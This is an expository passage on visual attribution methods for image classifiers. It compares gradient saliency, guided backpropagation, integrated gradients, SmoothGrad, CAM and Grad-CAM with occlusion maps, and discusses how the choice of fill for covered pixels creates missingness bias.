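| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Unit 2 was off during the forward run, so it contributed nothing to the activation in question, yet the deconvnet gives it the largest value. Unit 1 was on and lowered that activation. Its gradient is therefore −1, but the other two methods discard this negative signal.

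Zeiler and Fergus also tried the gradient's rule but rejected it because the pictures were much less clear. Guided backpropagation gives the sharpest pictures of the three and works without switches. Springenberg and colleagues noted that their method and the deconvnet both compute an "imputed version" of the gradient, not the true gradient.

Discarding the negative signals has a serious cost, which a small network with two pixels can show. Let the pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ be positive, and let two hidden units and two class scores be

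$$u_1=3x_1+2x_2,\quad u_2=x_1+2x_2,\quad S_{\text{dog}}=u_1-u_2,\quad S_{\text{cat}}=3u_2-u_1$$

Working this out gives $S_{\text{dog}}=2x_1$ and $S_{\text{cat}}=4x_2$, so each score depends on only one of the pixels.

| Values for $(x_1, x_2)$ | Dog score | Cat score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Deconvnet or guided backpropagation | (3, 2) | (3, 6) |

The dog score subtracts $u_2$, which cancels the influence of $x_2$. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation leave out the subtraction, so each method's map shows both pixels.

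Something similar happens in large networks. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) show a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat whose guided backpropagation maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" look almost the same. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) concludes that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both essentially recover parts of the input image. It attributes this to the backward ReLU and the local connections in convolutional networks, and for the deconvnet also to max pooling. Both methods therefore give finer detail than occlusion but largely fail to show which part of the photograph supports which class.

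### Small changes and covered patches

The linear approximation also shows how a gradient, which describes infinitesimal changes, relates to the drop in score from covering a whole patch. If $b$ is the baseline and the occluder at position $p$ covers the pixels in the set $p$, then

$$D_c(p)\approx\sum_{i\in p}g_i\,(x_i-b_i)$$

This is exact for a linear classifier. Even there, a saliency map differs from an occlusion map because it leaves out the factor $x_i-b_i$, which is how much covering changes the pixel. A pixel that already matches the occluder's grey can have a large gradient, although covering it has no effect.

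The sign of a gradient also has a different meaning from the sign in an occlusion map. A positive gradient means that brightening the pixel would raise the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, although both are evidence for "ball". They found that taking magnitudes, as Simonyan and colleagues did, gave clearer maps for ImageNet photographs. But magnitudes don't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, whereas the sign in an occlusion map does.

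For a deep network, the approximation can fail completely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)=\min(x,1)\quad\text{at } x=2$$

The output rises with $x$ until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At $x=2$ the function is flat, so the gradient is 0. Yet occluding the input by setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. This is called saturation. The input is responsible for the whole output, but a small change to it has no effect. Similarly, a classifier that is already certain of a dog from its face may have small gradients on the face pixels.

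At $x=0.5$ the function isn't saturated, and the methods compare differently:

| Value assigned to $x$, with 0 as the baseline | $x=0.5$ | $x=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times $x$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Deconvnet or guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 |
| Drop in output when $x$ becomes 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 1 |

The deconvnet gives 0 even at 0.5, because the signal reaches the ReLU as −1 and rectification removes it. This result depends on how the network computes the function. A network that computes $\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1)$ matches the original for every $x \geq 0$, but the deconvnet gives 1 at both points. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks with identical outputs should receive identical attributions. The gradient meets this requirement, which they call implementation invariance.

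### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to keep that advantage and avoid the failure at $x=2$. They call the second requirement sensitivity: if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature must receive a value other than zero. Their method, integrated gradients, computes the gradient at many points on a straight line from the baseline to the photograph:

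$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(b+t\,(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

With a black baseline, the points on the line are copies of the photograph, from black to full brightness. For $f(x)=\min(x,1)$ at $x=2$, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the drop in $f$ when $x$ is set to 0.

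The values for all the pixels add up to $S_c(x)-S_c(b)$, a property called completeness. A computer has to approximate the integral with a finite number of steps, and the error can be checked by comparing the sum of the values with this difference. In the example, the true difference is 1, while five equal steps give 0.8 and 25 give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5%.

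The method gives a value for every pixel and can show structures much smaller than an occluder. Sundararajan and colleagues apply it to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and show a scan in which the values concentrate on a few pixels that appear to be lesions. The values are positive at the edges of the lesions and negative inside them. They conclude that the network focuses on the boundaries, though a single scan is weak evidence for this. An occluder large enough to hide a lesion would have given one value for the edge and interior together.

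Even when attributions satisfy completeness, a pixel's value can differ from the effect of removing that pixel. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients assigns 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Setting either input to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion would assign 1 to each, for a total of twice the actual output. The Shapley-Shubik method from economics, which averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could change from their baseline values, assigns 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result over another seems somewhat subjective.

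They nevertheless argued that integrated gradients is special, because only methods that add up gradients along a path satisfy a certain set of axioms, and only the straight path, which it uses, always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repaired the argument with four new sets of axioms, each satisfied only by integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods. A user who doesn't need those axioms has less reason to prefer integrated gradients.

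The results also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is black, the factor $x_i-b_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so a black ball cannot appear in the map, however much the network relies on it.

### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps often look like scattered dots. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that this happens because the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look the same, though they accept that the dots may accurately reflect what the network does. They added a slight random change to one photograph in small steps and followed the gradient at a single pixel. The gradient changed considerably, even though a person could not tell the first image from the last and the network classified every image correctly.

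For example, the function $f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its gradient, $1+10\cos(1000x)$, swings between −9 and 11. Someone who measures the gradient at one point might conclude that $x$ strongly lowers the output. Changing $x$ from 1 to 0 reduces the output by about 1, which correctly shows that $x$ raises it.

SmoothGrad keeps the gradient but averages it over $n$ noisy copies of the photograph:

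$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^{n}M_c(x+\varepsilon_m),\qquad \varepsilon_m\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 cancels the ripple and leaves an average gradient of about 1. For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best. Going beyond 50 copies made little visible difference.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" compared maps for a random sample of 200 images and judged SmoothGrad's more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation gave sharper maps but tended to fail on images with uniform backgrounds. There was no ground truth, so "coherent" meant that the highlights lay on the object and not on the background. That criterion rewards maps that look sensible and would count against an accurate map of a network that relied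 on the background. Randomisation tests later showed that an attractive map may depend little on the network's weights.

SmoothGrad doesn't solve saturation. For $\min(x,1)$ at $x=2$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 almost never takes $x$ below 1, so the average gradient stays near zero. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad address different faults, and Smilkov and colleagues found that combining them gave more coherent maps than integrated gradients alone.

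Adding noise also pushes some pixels outside the valid range, for example by making a white pixel brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes much of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad's maps to these out-of-range samples. It measures the effect by the probability that a sample falls out of range and reports values as high as 12.6%. To address this, it adapts the sampling.

Display choices can change a map's appearance just as much. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and Smilkov and colleagues warn that a colour scale wide enough to include them can leave the map almost entirely black. They recommend capping values at the 99th percentile. Capping makes the map easier to read but hides how far the top 1% of pixels stand out.

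### Class activation mapping

The strongest feature map in layer 5 can mislead because it may hardly affect the class score, as the text on the car did in Zeiler and Fergus's photograph. Class activation mapping, or CAM, weights each feature map by its effect on the class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced it for networks that end in global average pooling, a step that reduces each of the last feature maps to its average. The class score is then a weighted sum of these averages. Leaving out the constant that turns a sum into an average,

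$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c\sum_{i,j}a_k(i,j)=\sum_{i,j}\underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c\,a_k(i,j)}_{M_c(i,j)}$$

The first expression adds up each feature map and then combines the maps. The second combines the maps at each position and then adds up the positions, which gives the same total. The class activation map, $M_c(i,j)$, divides the class score exactly among the grid positions. Enlarging it to the size of the photograph produces a heat map.

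In the earlier simplified car wheel example, CAM gives the text a total of 1 and the wheel a total of 4, so the wheel stands out even though the text map is five times as active.

The price is a change of architecture. The 2012 network has fully connected layers between its last feature maps and the class scores, so the simple sum doesn't apply. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers from three well-known networks, added a convolutional layer and average pooling, and trained the networks further. They then drew a box around the largest region with values above 20% of the map's maximum. The table gives top-5 errors on the ImageNet validation images, in per cent:

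| Architecture | Classification, original | Classification, modified | Localisation, gradient saliency | Localisation, CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 19.5 | 26.3 | 52.6 | 52.2 |
| VGGnet | 11.4 | 12.2 | 51.5 | 45.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11.3 | 13.2 | 50.6 | 43.0 |

CAM located objects clearly better than gradient saliency in two of the three architectures. In AlexNet the advantage almost disappeared, probably because the modified network misclassified many more images, and each misclassified image also counts as a localisation error. When Zhou and colleagues added two more convolutional layers, AlexNet's classification error fell to 20.9% and its localisation error to 49.5%.

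On the test images, GoogLeNet with CAM had a localisation error of 42.9%, compared with 46.4% for Simonyan and colleagues' 2013 entry. Zhou and colleagues lowered the CAM error to 37.1% with a more elaborate way of choosing boxes, which had helped on the validation images. GoogLeNet trained on bounding boxes had an error of 26.7%.

The type of pooling also affected the maps. A version of GoogLeNet that kept only the maximum of each feature map classified about as well but had a higher localisation error, at 45.3%. Zhou and colleagues explain that using the maximum rewards the network for finding one distinctive part of an object, while using the average rewards it for finding all of them.

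### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the need to change the network. Their method, Grad-CAM, estimates each feature map's weight from the gradient of the class score:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_k(i,j)},\qquad L_c(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_k^c\,a_k(i,j)\Big)$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid. In words, the weight of a map is the average effect on the score of slightly raising one of its activations. In a network that ends in global average pooling, this effect is the same at every position and proportional to $w_k^c$. Grad-CAM then gives the same picture as CAM, apart from the final ReLU.

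The ReLU removes regions with negative totals. Selvaraju and colleagues reason that these regions probably belong to other classes, and they found that localisation was worse without the ReLU. But removing these regions also means the map cannot show evidence against a class.

On VGG-16, a 16-layer network, Grad-CAM and CAM located objects about equally well. Grad-CAM's localization error was 56.5% with one guess and 46.4% with five, and CAM's was 57.2% and 45.1%. Grad-CAM used the original network, which has a lower classification error than the modified version CAM requires.

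Selvaraju and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM with occlusion. In their photograph of the boxer and the tiger cat, the two methods highlighted very similar regions for each class, and Grad-CAM took orders of magnitude less computation. The two methods may disagree on other images, because Grad-CAM simplifies the network in two ways.

Grad-CAM simplifies by averaging the score's gradients over each feature map, which can hide a map that affects the score. Suppose a map has activations (5, 0) at two positions, and the gradients there are 1 and −1. The average is zero, so the map is ignored, but if the score is linear in these activations, removing the 5 would lower it by 5. Relying on gradients is also a simplification, because they can be close to zero when the score is saturated.

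Many later variants target these weaknesses. According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), Grad-CAM++ changes the rule for weighting the gradients, and Integrated Grad-CAM adds up Grad-CAM scores along a path so that the result depends less on a single point. Score-CAM uses no gradients. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes it as masking the image with each feature map and weighting that map by the score the masked image receives. Score-CAM is therefore similar to occlusion, except that its masks come from the network, and it also requires many runs.

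Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, and smoothly enlarging them to the size of the photograph hides two limits on their precision. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell corresponds to 16 by 16 pixels of the photograph. The evidence in a cell may also come from well outside it, since Xiang and colleagues measured receptive fields about 104 pixels wide in that layer.

To recover detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. For "tiger cat", it shows the stripes on the cat and leaves out the dog. The coarse grid separates the cat from the dog, but the stripes come from guided backpropagation, which barely distinguishes between classes, so the picture is little evidence that the network used the stripes to tell a tiger cat from other cats. Covering or blurring the stripes and recording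 the score would test this.

### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

Grad-CAM needs a grid of activations, but a vision transformer has a list of tokens. A common solution is to take the tokens from a normalisation layer at the end of the network and arrange them in a grid according to the image patches they started from. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses this approach in comparing several attribution methods on images including chest X-rays.

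A Grad-CAM map depends heavily on the layer it is computed from. In the original vision transformer, the classifier uses only the class token, so the patch tokens that leave the last block have no effect on the score. Their gradients are zero, and a Grad-CAM map computed from them would be blank. The experimenter has to compute the map from the tokens before the last self-attention step, or use a network whose classifier averages all the tokens.

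*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. It found that researchers often treat adapting the method from convolutional networks as trivial and leave important choices unstated: where to read the features, which gradient to use, how to rebuild the grid and how to combine the values. Two papers can therefore report "Grad-CAM" results that were computed differently.

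Even a fully specified map can highlight the wrong part of the photograph, because tokens take in information from other patches. The input gradient and integrated gradients avoid this problem by tracing the score back to the pixels, and occlusion avoids it by changing the pixels directly.

### Speed and detail compared with occlusion

The table compares the work for one photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. It assumes, as a rough guide, that a backward pass takes as long as a forward run:

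| Method | Passes through the network | Finest detail in the map |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, 32-pixel square, stride 8 | 625 | limited by the square |
| Deconvnet, gradient saliency or guided backpropagation | 2 | one pixel |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 100 | one pixel |
| Integrated gradients, 20 to 300 steps | 40 to 600 | one pixel |
| CAM | 1 | 14 × 14 grid |
| Grad-CAM | fewer than 2 | 14 × 14 grid |

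For the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, this occlusion setting takes more than 31 million runs, while gradient saliency takes 100,000 passes. Integrated gradients with 300 steps takes about as much computation as occlusion, so its advantage is then the detail of its maps.

CAM and Grad-CAM lack pixel-level detail but distinguish classes well. Gradient saliency has that detail and is in principle class-specific, but it is noisy and fails where the score is saturated.

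The numbers in the maps also mean different things. An occlusion value of 2 means that the score fell by 2 when the experimenter covered that patch with a particular fill. A gradient is a rate of change that may hold only for changes too small to see. A CAM value is a share of the score the network computed for the original image. Covering the region can change the score by a different amount, because the occluder may excite other units or alter activations at neighbouring positions. Grad-CAM values have no such interpretation in general, and most users rescale them from 0 to 1. A region at 0.8 in one photograph is therefore not necessarily more important than a region at 0.4 in another, and even a photograph with little evidence for the class can produce a bright red spot.

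## What to put in place of the covered pixels

A convolutional network needs a number at every pixel, so an experimenter who removes part of a photograph has to put something in its place, and the network responds to the replacement too. MathWorks' *Network Visualization Based on Occlusion Sensitivity* gives an example. ResNet-50 correctly labels a photograph of a person playing a French horn. Covering part of the horn with a grey square of 71 by 71 pixels changes the label to "notebook", but when the same square covers the player's head, the label is still "French horn".

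When Zeiler and Fergus covered the Pomeranian's face, their network predicted "tennis ball", which was also in the picture. Here "notebook" most likely comes from the square itself, which is a flat rectangle with sharp edges. The probability of "French horn" therefore falls both because the square hides part of the horn and because it looks like a notebook. An occlusion map shows only the combined effect of the two.

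Some invented scores for a network with two classes show how much the second reason can matter:

| | Horn score | Notebook score | Horn probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing covered | 6 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Part of the horn gone, nothing added | 4 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Grey square over part of the horn | 4 | 5 | 0.27 |
| Grey square over the head | 6 | 5 | 0.73 |

The second row gives the result the experimenter wants but can't measure. Losing part of the horn lowers the probability by only 0.04, but covering that part with the square lowers it by 0.72 in total. The square also lowers the probability by 0.26 when it covers the head, although the head affects neither score. A map of horn scores would avoid the error in this example, but in a real network the square's edges could lower the horn score directly.

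Comparing positions helps separate the effect of hiding a region from the effect of the square itself, because the same square appears in every run. MathWorks moved a grey square across an entire photograph of a horn and found the largest effect at the valves and valve slides, not at the bell. This comparison is more trustworthy than any single value in the map, but the square's own effect still varies somewhat with position, because grey stands out against brass and almost disappears against a grey wall.

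### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the problem on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of them. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50 and deleted the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They tested three removal orders: random, most salient first and least salient first. For both networks, they ranked the patches by salience using the saliency map of a standard ResNet-50.

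One photograph shows a flatworm. ResNet-50 misclassified it in all three orders, as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". These labels fit a pattern of black squares better than a worm. ViT-S still classified it as "flatworm" in two orders and changed to "sea slug" in the other.

The same thing happened across the whole set. When Jain and colleagues blacked out a random half of each image, ResNet-50's answers were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". They call this missingness bias. If hiding half of a photograph only removed evidence, the network would still make errors, but its wrong answers would tend to resemble whatever remained visible. To test this, they measured how closely each new answer was related to the original one in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Once they had covered a quarter of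 the image, ResNet-50's new answers were largely unrelated to the original ones. ViT-S continued to give related answers, and its predictions stayed spread over the classes.

Removing the least salient patches first also changed ResNet-50's predictions quickly, which is hard to explain as a loss of evidence. Results were similar for ResNet-18, InceptionV3 and VGG-16, and for superpixels instead of square patches.

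In another test, Jain and colleagues took 21,634 photographs containing people, removed the people, and checked whether two networks that list every object in a picture changed their lists of the other objects. Some change is legitimate, since a person holding a racket is evidence for the racket. But the same people were removed for both networks, so the loss of such evidence doesn't by itself explain why ResNet-50's lists changed more than the other network's.

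These experiments cover far more of the image than a sliding occluder. In many of their example pictures, Jain and colleagues removed 75 patches, or 38% of the image, whereas a 32-pixel square covers 2% and MathWorks' square covers 10%. They also found less bias with very large patches than with small ones. A single square therefore probably causes less trouble than black patches scattered over half the photograph, though the French horn example shows that covering 10% can be enough to cause problems.

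### Dropping tokens

Deleting tokens comes closer than any other method so far to removing part of an image without replacing it. Once the transformer has turned the patches into tokens, the experimenter discards the tokens for the covered patches and passes the rest to the self-attention layers, which accept any number of tokens. The remaining tokens keep their position codes, so the network still has information about how far apart their patches are. Because the deletion happens before the first self-attention step, the remaining tokens have received no information from the covered patches.

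Some of ViT-S's advantage over ResNet-50 comes from its architecture or training rather than from token dropping. When Jain and colleagues painted patches black for ViT-S instead of dropping the tokens, they still found much less bias than in ResNet-50. Dropping the tokens reduced the bias further.

Dropping tokens works only on transformers, and the smallest region it can remove is one token. If an occluder touches part of a patch, Jain and colleagues drop the whole token, so they remove slightly more than the occluder covers. A token is also either present or absent, which rules out soft-edged occluders. An input with very few tokens, such as the isolated bird parts in Tomczyk and colleagues' tests, may be as unfamiliar to the network as a black patch.

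Blacking out patches of an image can make a vision transformer misclassify it. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a fine-tuned ViT correctly labels as a tumour. When they black out irrelevant patches, leaving the tumour visible, the prediction changes to "healthy". Even when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely, predictions across scans drifted towards "healthy".

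They measure the bias with a formula that Jain and colleagues introduced for this purpose. Let $p_c$ be the share of original images that the network assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ the share after masking. The bias is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

$$B=\sum_c q_c\log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a network labels half of the scans "healthy" before masking and 90% afterwards, $B$ is 0.37. If the proportions don't change, it is zero. $B$ is a crude measure because it compares only these proportions. If the two labels were equally common, a network that swapped "healthy" and "tumour" on every scan after masking would also score zero. $B$ also increases when the change is legitimate, since hiding a tumour completely should make "healthy" more frequent.

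### The effect on explanations

Jain and colleagues examined how missingness bias affects LIME, a widely used attribution method. LIME covers random combinations of image regions, records the network's output for each altered image and fits a linear model to the results, with one weight per region. The regions with the largest weights form the explanation. Jain and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies of each photograph. Each copy can have many regions covered at once, so LIME is much more exposed to missingness bias than a method that slides a single square across the image.

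They ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the top regions by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of regions in both lists divided by the number in either. The explanations agreed hardly more than random ones did. Agreement was perfect for ViT-S with dropped tokens, but only because that calculation uses no fill colour.

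A more informative test covers the regions that an explanation ranks highest and counts how often the network's answer changes. Jain and colleagues ran this test on ResNet-50 and ViT-S, comparing four explanations for each network: its own, one from the same architecture trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. ResNet-50's answers changed at about the same rate with all four. ViT-S's answers changed fastest with its own explanation, followed by the one from the same architecture with a different seed.

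The ResNet-50 result has two interpretations. LIME may have picked the wrong regions, or it may have picked reasonable ones and the black patches used in the test changed the answers wherever they were. Jain and colleagues favour the second interpretation of the test, which seems right because even random patches changed the answers quickly. Either way, with a black fill the experimenter cannot tell a good explanation of ResNet-50 from a random one.

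### Constant colours, noise and blur

The simplest fill is a constant colour, but this assumes that the network treats that colour as empty, which there is little reason to expect. Even the popular choice of "zero" is ambiguous. Many networks subtract the average colour from the image before the first layer, so zero means black before the subtraction and the average colour after it.

Changing the colour doesn't remove the bias. Jain and colleagues tried the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image, and a random colour for each pixel. The results for ResNet-50 closely matched those for black.

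Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, report a photograph of a sticking plaster in which LIME failed to rank the plaster as the most important region with any of eight fills. The fills included black, the mean colour of the image, the mean colour of the superpixel and several averages of neighbouring or border colours. Lindl and colleagues describe two causes of such failures. The fill may be close to the original colour, so that covering the object hardly changes the pixels, or the outline of the superpixel may reveal the object. They believe that the plaster is the right answer partly because the gradient is large there, which is suggestive but doesn't prove it. If they are right, the example weakens the common safeguard of comparing several fills, because eight constant fills can agree and all be wrong.

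To make their discrepancy maps, Zhou and colleagues filled the region with random pixels instead of a fixed colour. Early filters respond to the small, sharp contrasts in noise, which weakens the assumption that noise doesn't resemble anything the network has learned. The experimenter can repeat a position with fresh random pixels and average the results, which reduces the effect of any particular set of pixels but not the effect of using noise.

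Blur keeps the colours of the covered region and avoids hard edges. It works if the network depends on fine detail, but not if coarse shape and colour are enough. Jain and colleagues blurred regions with a Gaussian filter ($\sigma$ = 10 pixels) and found less missingness bias in ResNet-50 than with fills that ignore the image, though some remained. They could still roughly tell what an entirely blurred photograph showed, so part of the improvement may come from evidence that the blur didn't remove. Blur also fails on smooth regions. If the network recognises a beach scene by its even blue sky, a blurred sky looks the same and the map shows no effect.

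Noise and black patches hide the content thoroughly but produce unfamiliar images, while blur hides less but produces more familiar ones. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested fills including single values, noise, local averages, shuffled pixels and ones that preserve part of the image's frequency spectrum. They found this trade-off across the fills, and none both removed the content well and kept the image familiar. They measured removal by how far the class scores fell, and unfamiliarity by the distance from the altered image to the nearest training image, calculated from the network's activations.

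They also replaced entire images with each fill, and for most fills the network confidently predicted some class. This test is easy to run before making an occlusion map. If the network labels a fill "notebook" with high confidence, that fill is a poor way to represent missing information.

### Prediction difference analysis

Instead of choosing one fill, Zintgraf et al. (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, average over many plausible ones. Their method, prediction difference analysis, goes through the image patch by patch. For each patch $w$, it draws $S$ replacements from a probability model of what the patch might contain, given the pixels around it. It runs the network on every version $x^{(s)}$ and averages the probabilities of class $c$:

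$$p(c\mid x_{\setminus w})\approx\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p\big(c\mid x^{(s)}\big)$$

Here $x_{\setminus w}$ means the image with the content of $w$ unknown. The value of the patch is the difference in log odds between the original image and this average:

$$\mathrm{WE}_w=\log_2\frac{p(c\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)}-\log_2\frac{p(c\mid x_{\setminus w})}{1-p(c\mid x_{\setminus w})}$$

Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 for the original image. The odds are 4 to 1, and their base-2 logarithm is 2. With three sampled replacements for the patch, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which average 0.5. The odds are then even and their logarithm is 0, so the patch has a value of 2 − 0 = 2. The sign means the same as in an ordinary occlusion map, and the method averages values where patches overlap, as Captum does.

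Zintgraf and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet photographs and to MRI scans of the brain. It is a principled way to estimate what the network would predict without the patch, if the probability model is good. In practice, that model is a Gaussian distribution fitted to small areas of images, and it uses only a slightly larger patch around the hidden one. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) objects that this ignores the rest of the picture, even though the same local patch can mean different things in different scenes.

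Computing time is another difficulty. With a 15-pixel patch, a stride of 1 and ten samples per position, one photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes 441,000 runs of the network. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis* reports that a single image could take more than an hour with some large models.

The sampling also changes what the map measures. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), an earlier account of the method, explains that to look important, a region must now both matter for the class and be hard to predict from its neighbours. A patch in the middle of a zebra's flank might therefore look unimportant even if the network relies heavily on stripes. The surrounding stripes show how the pattern continues, so the samples contain stripes too and the probability hardly changes.

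### Generated fill-in

Image generators can use the whole picture as context and fill the covered region with something much more convincing than a Gaussian sample. Sridhar and colleagues trace the idea to *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang and colleagues, 2018) and to Agarwal and Nguyen. According to Lindl and colleagues, Agarwal and Nguyen replaced LIME's coloured superpixels with content from the inpainting network DeepFill and found that the explanations became more accurate and robust. All such methods rely on the generator to paint what would have been there if the object had been absent.

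Lindl and colleagues kept this design but used a newer inpainting network, LaMa. They compared how natural the altered images looked by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the distribution of a network's activations for real images with that for altered ones. Lower values mean that the two sets are more alike. They used 10,000 real photographs and five altered copies of each:

| Fill for the covered superpixels | FID |
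|---|---|
| Mean colour of the superpixel | 30.5 |
| DeepFill | 56.5 |
| LaMa | 6.7 |

In this comparison the older generator did worse than plain colour, so a generated fill doesn't always look natural. LaMa's result is excellent, but FID doesn't measure whether the fill removed the object. A generator that repainted every hidden object perfectly would have an FID close to zero and would make every occlusion map blank.

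In a photograph of three rose hips, the superpixel covered the rose hips but left thin traces at their edges. LaMa painted them back in from those traces, and the network's confidence stayed high. Lindl and colleagues then widened the mask by a few pixels on every side to hide the traces. In their examples, a margin of 8 pixels made the objects disappear, and the confidence fell sharply.

A wider mask deals with leftover edges, but other clues can lie much further away. If an experimenter covers a Pomeranian's face and leaves its body visible, a dog's face is the most plausible replacement. A perfect generator would probably paint one, and the face would then look unimportant on the map. A generator that predicts the hidden content more accurately can restore more of the evidence that the mask removed.

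Picard and colleagues describe a case in which a good fill-in could mislead. Suppose a network recognises huskies only by the snow behind them. If the experimenter covers the snow, the generator paints more snow and the score doesn't change. If the experimenter covers the dog, the generator paints snow there too, and the score may rise. The resulting map would show no effect for the snow and would mark the dog as evidence against "husky", even though the network relies on the snow and ignores the dog. A plain grey fill has other faults, but it would be more likely to reveal the network's reliance on the snow.

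Diffusion models, a newer type of image generator, process the entire image while they fill the hole, so the pixels outside the mask change slightly too. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) describes this effect in the context of detecting generated images, but it also matters for occlusion, because a change in the score may then come from anywhere in the picture. Copying the original pixels back outside the mask fixes this, and the seam can be blended if necessary.

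### A blank image for one particular network

Picard and colleagues conclude that a fill should depend on the network and not on the photograph. Grey looks empty to people, but what counts as empty for a network depends on its training. They therefore compute an image for which the activations of the second-to-last layer are as close to zero as possible:

$$\varphi^*=\arg\min_\varphi\big\|f_\ell\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\|^2,\qquad b=\mathcal F^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi^*})$$

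Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to that layer and $\mathcal F^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which builds an image from wave patterns. The wave strengths, $r$, stay fixed at their average over the dataset, so the image has roughly the mix of coarse and fine structure found in real photographs. The optimisation changes only $\varphi$, which determines where the waves lie. If the optimisation succeeds completely, the final layer receives only zeros, and every class score equals that layer's learned constant.

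The resulting images differ greatly between networks, which supports the idea that no single fill is neutral for all of them. Picard and colleagues report that these images balance removal and unfamiliarity better than any of the fixed fills, but their measures favour this result. They judge removal by the class scores, which the optimisation pushes towards constants. They judge unfamiliarity by the distance between an image's activations and those of the nearest training image, and a point near zero can't be further from that training image than the training image is from zero. The method also optimises a whole image, so a small piece of the result pasted onto a dog's face still creates edges and may not produce zero activations there.

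### Training with masked images

Another approach is to keep the fill and train the network on images with covered patches. Simonyan and colleagues did this as early as 2013, though for another purpose. They set random parts of their training images to zero as a form of data augmentation, meaning artificial variation that makes a network more robust. They mention it only in passing and didn't make occlusion maps. But because their network was trained on partly covered images, a grey square might well have produced fewer artefacts there than in a network trained on whole photographs.

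Jain and colleagues tested the remedy by retraining ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out. The retrained network kept its original answers much longer as they removed patches. The test of LIME explanations also began to work, because removing the patches picked by the network's own explanation now changed its answers faster than removing those picked by the other three. Retraining ViT-S with dropped tokens made little difference, because it had already behaved reasonably.

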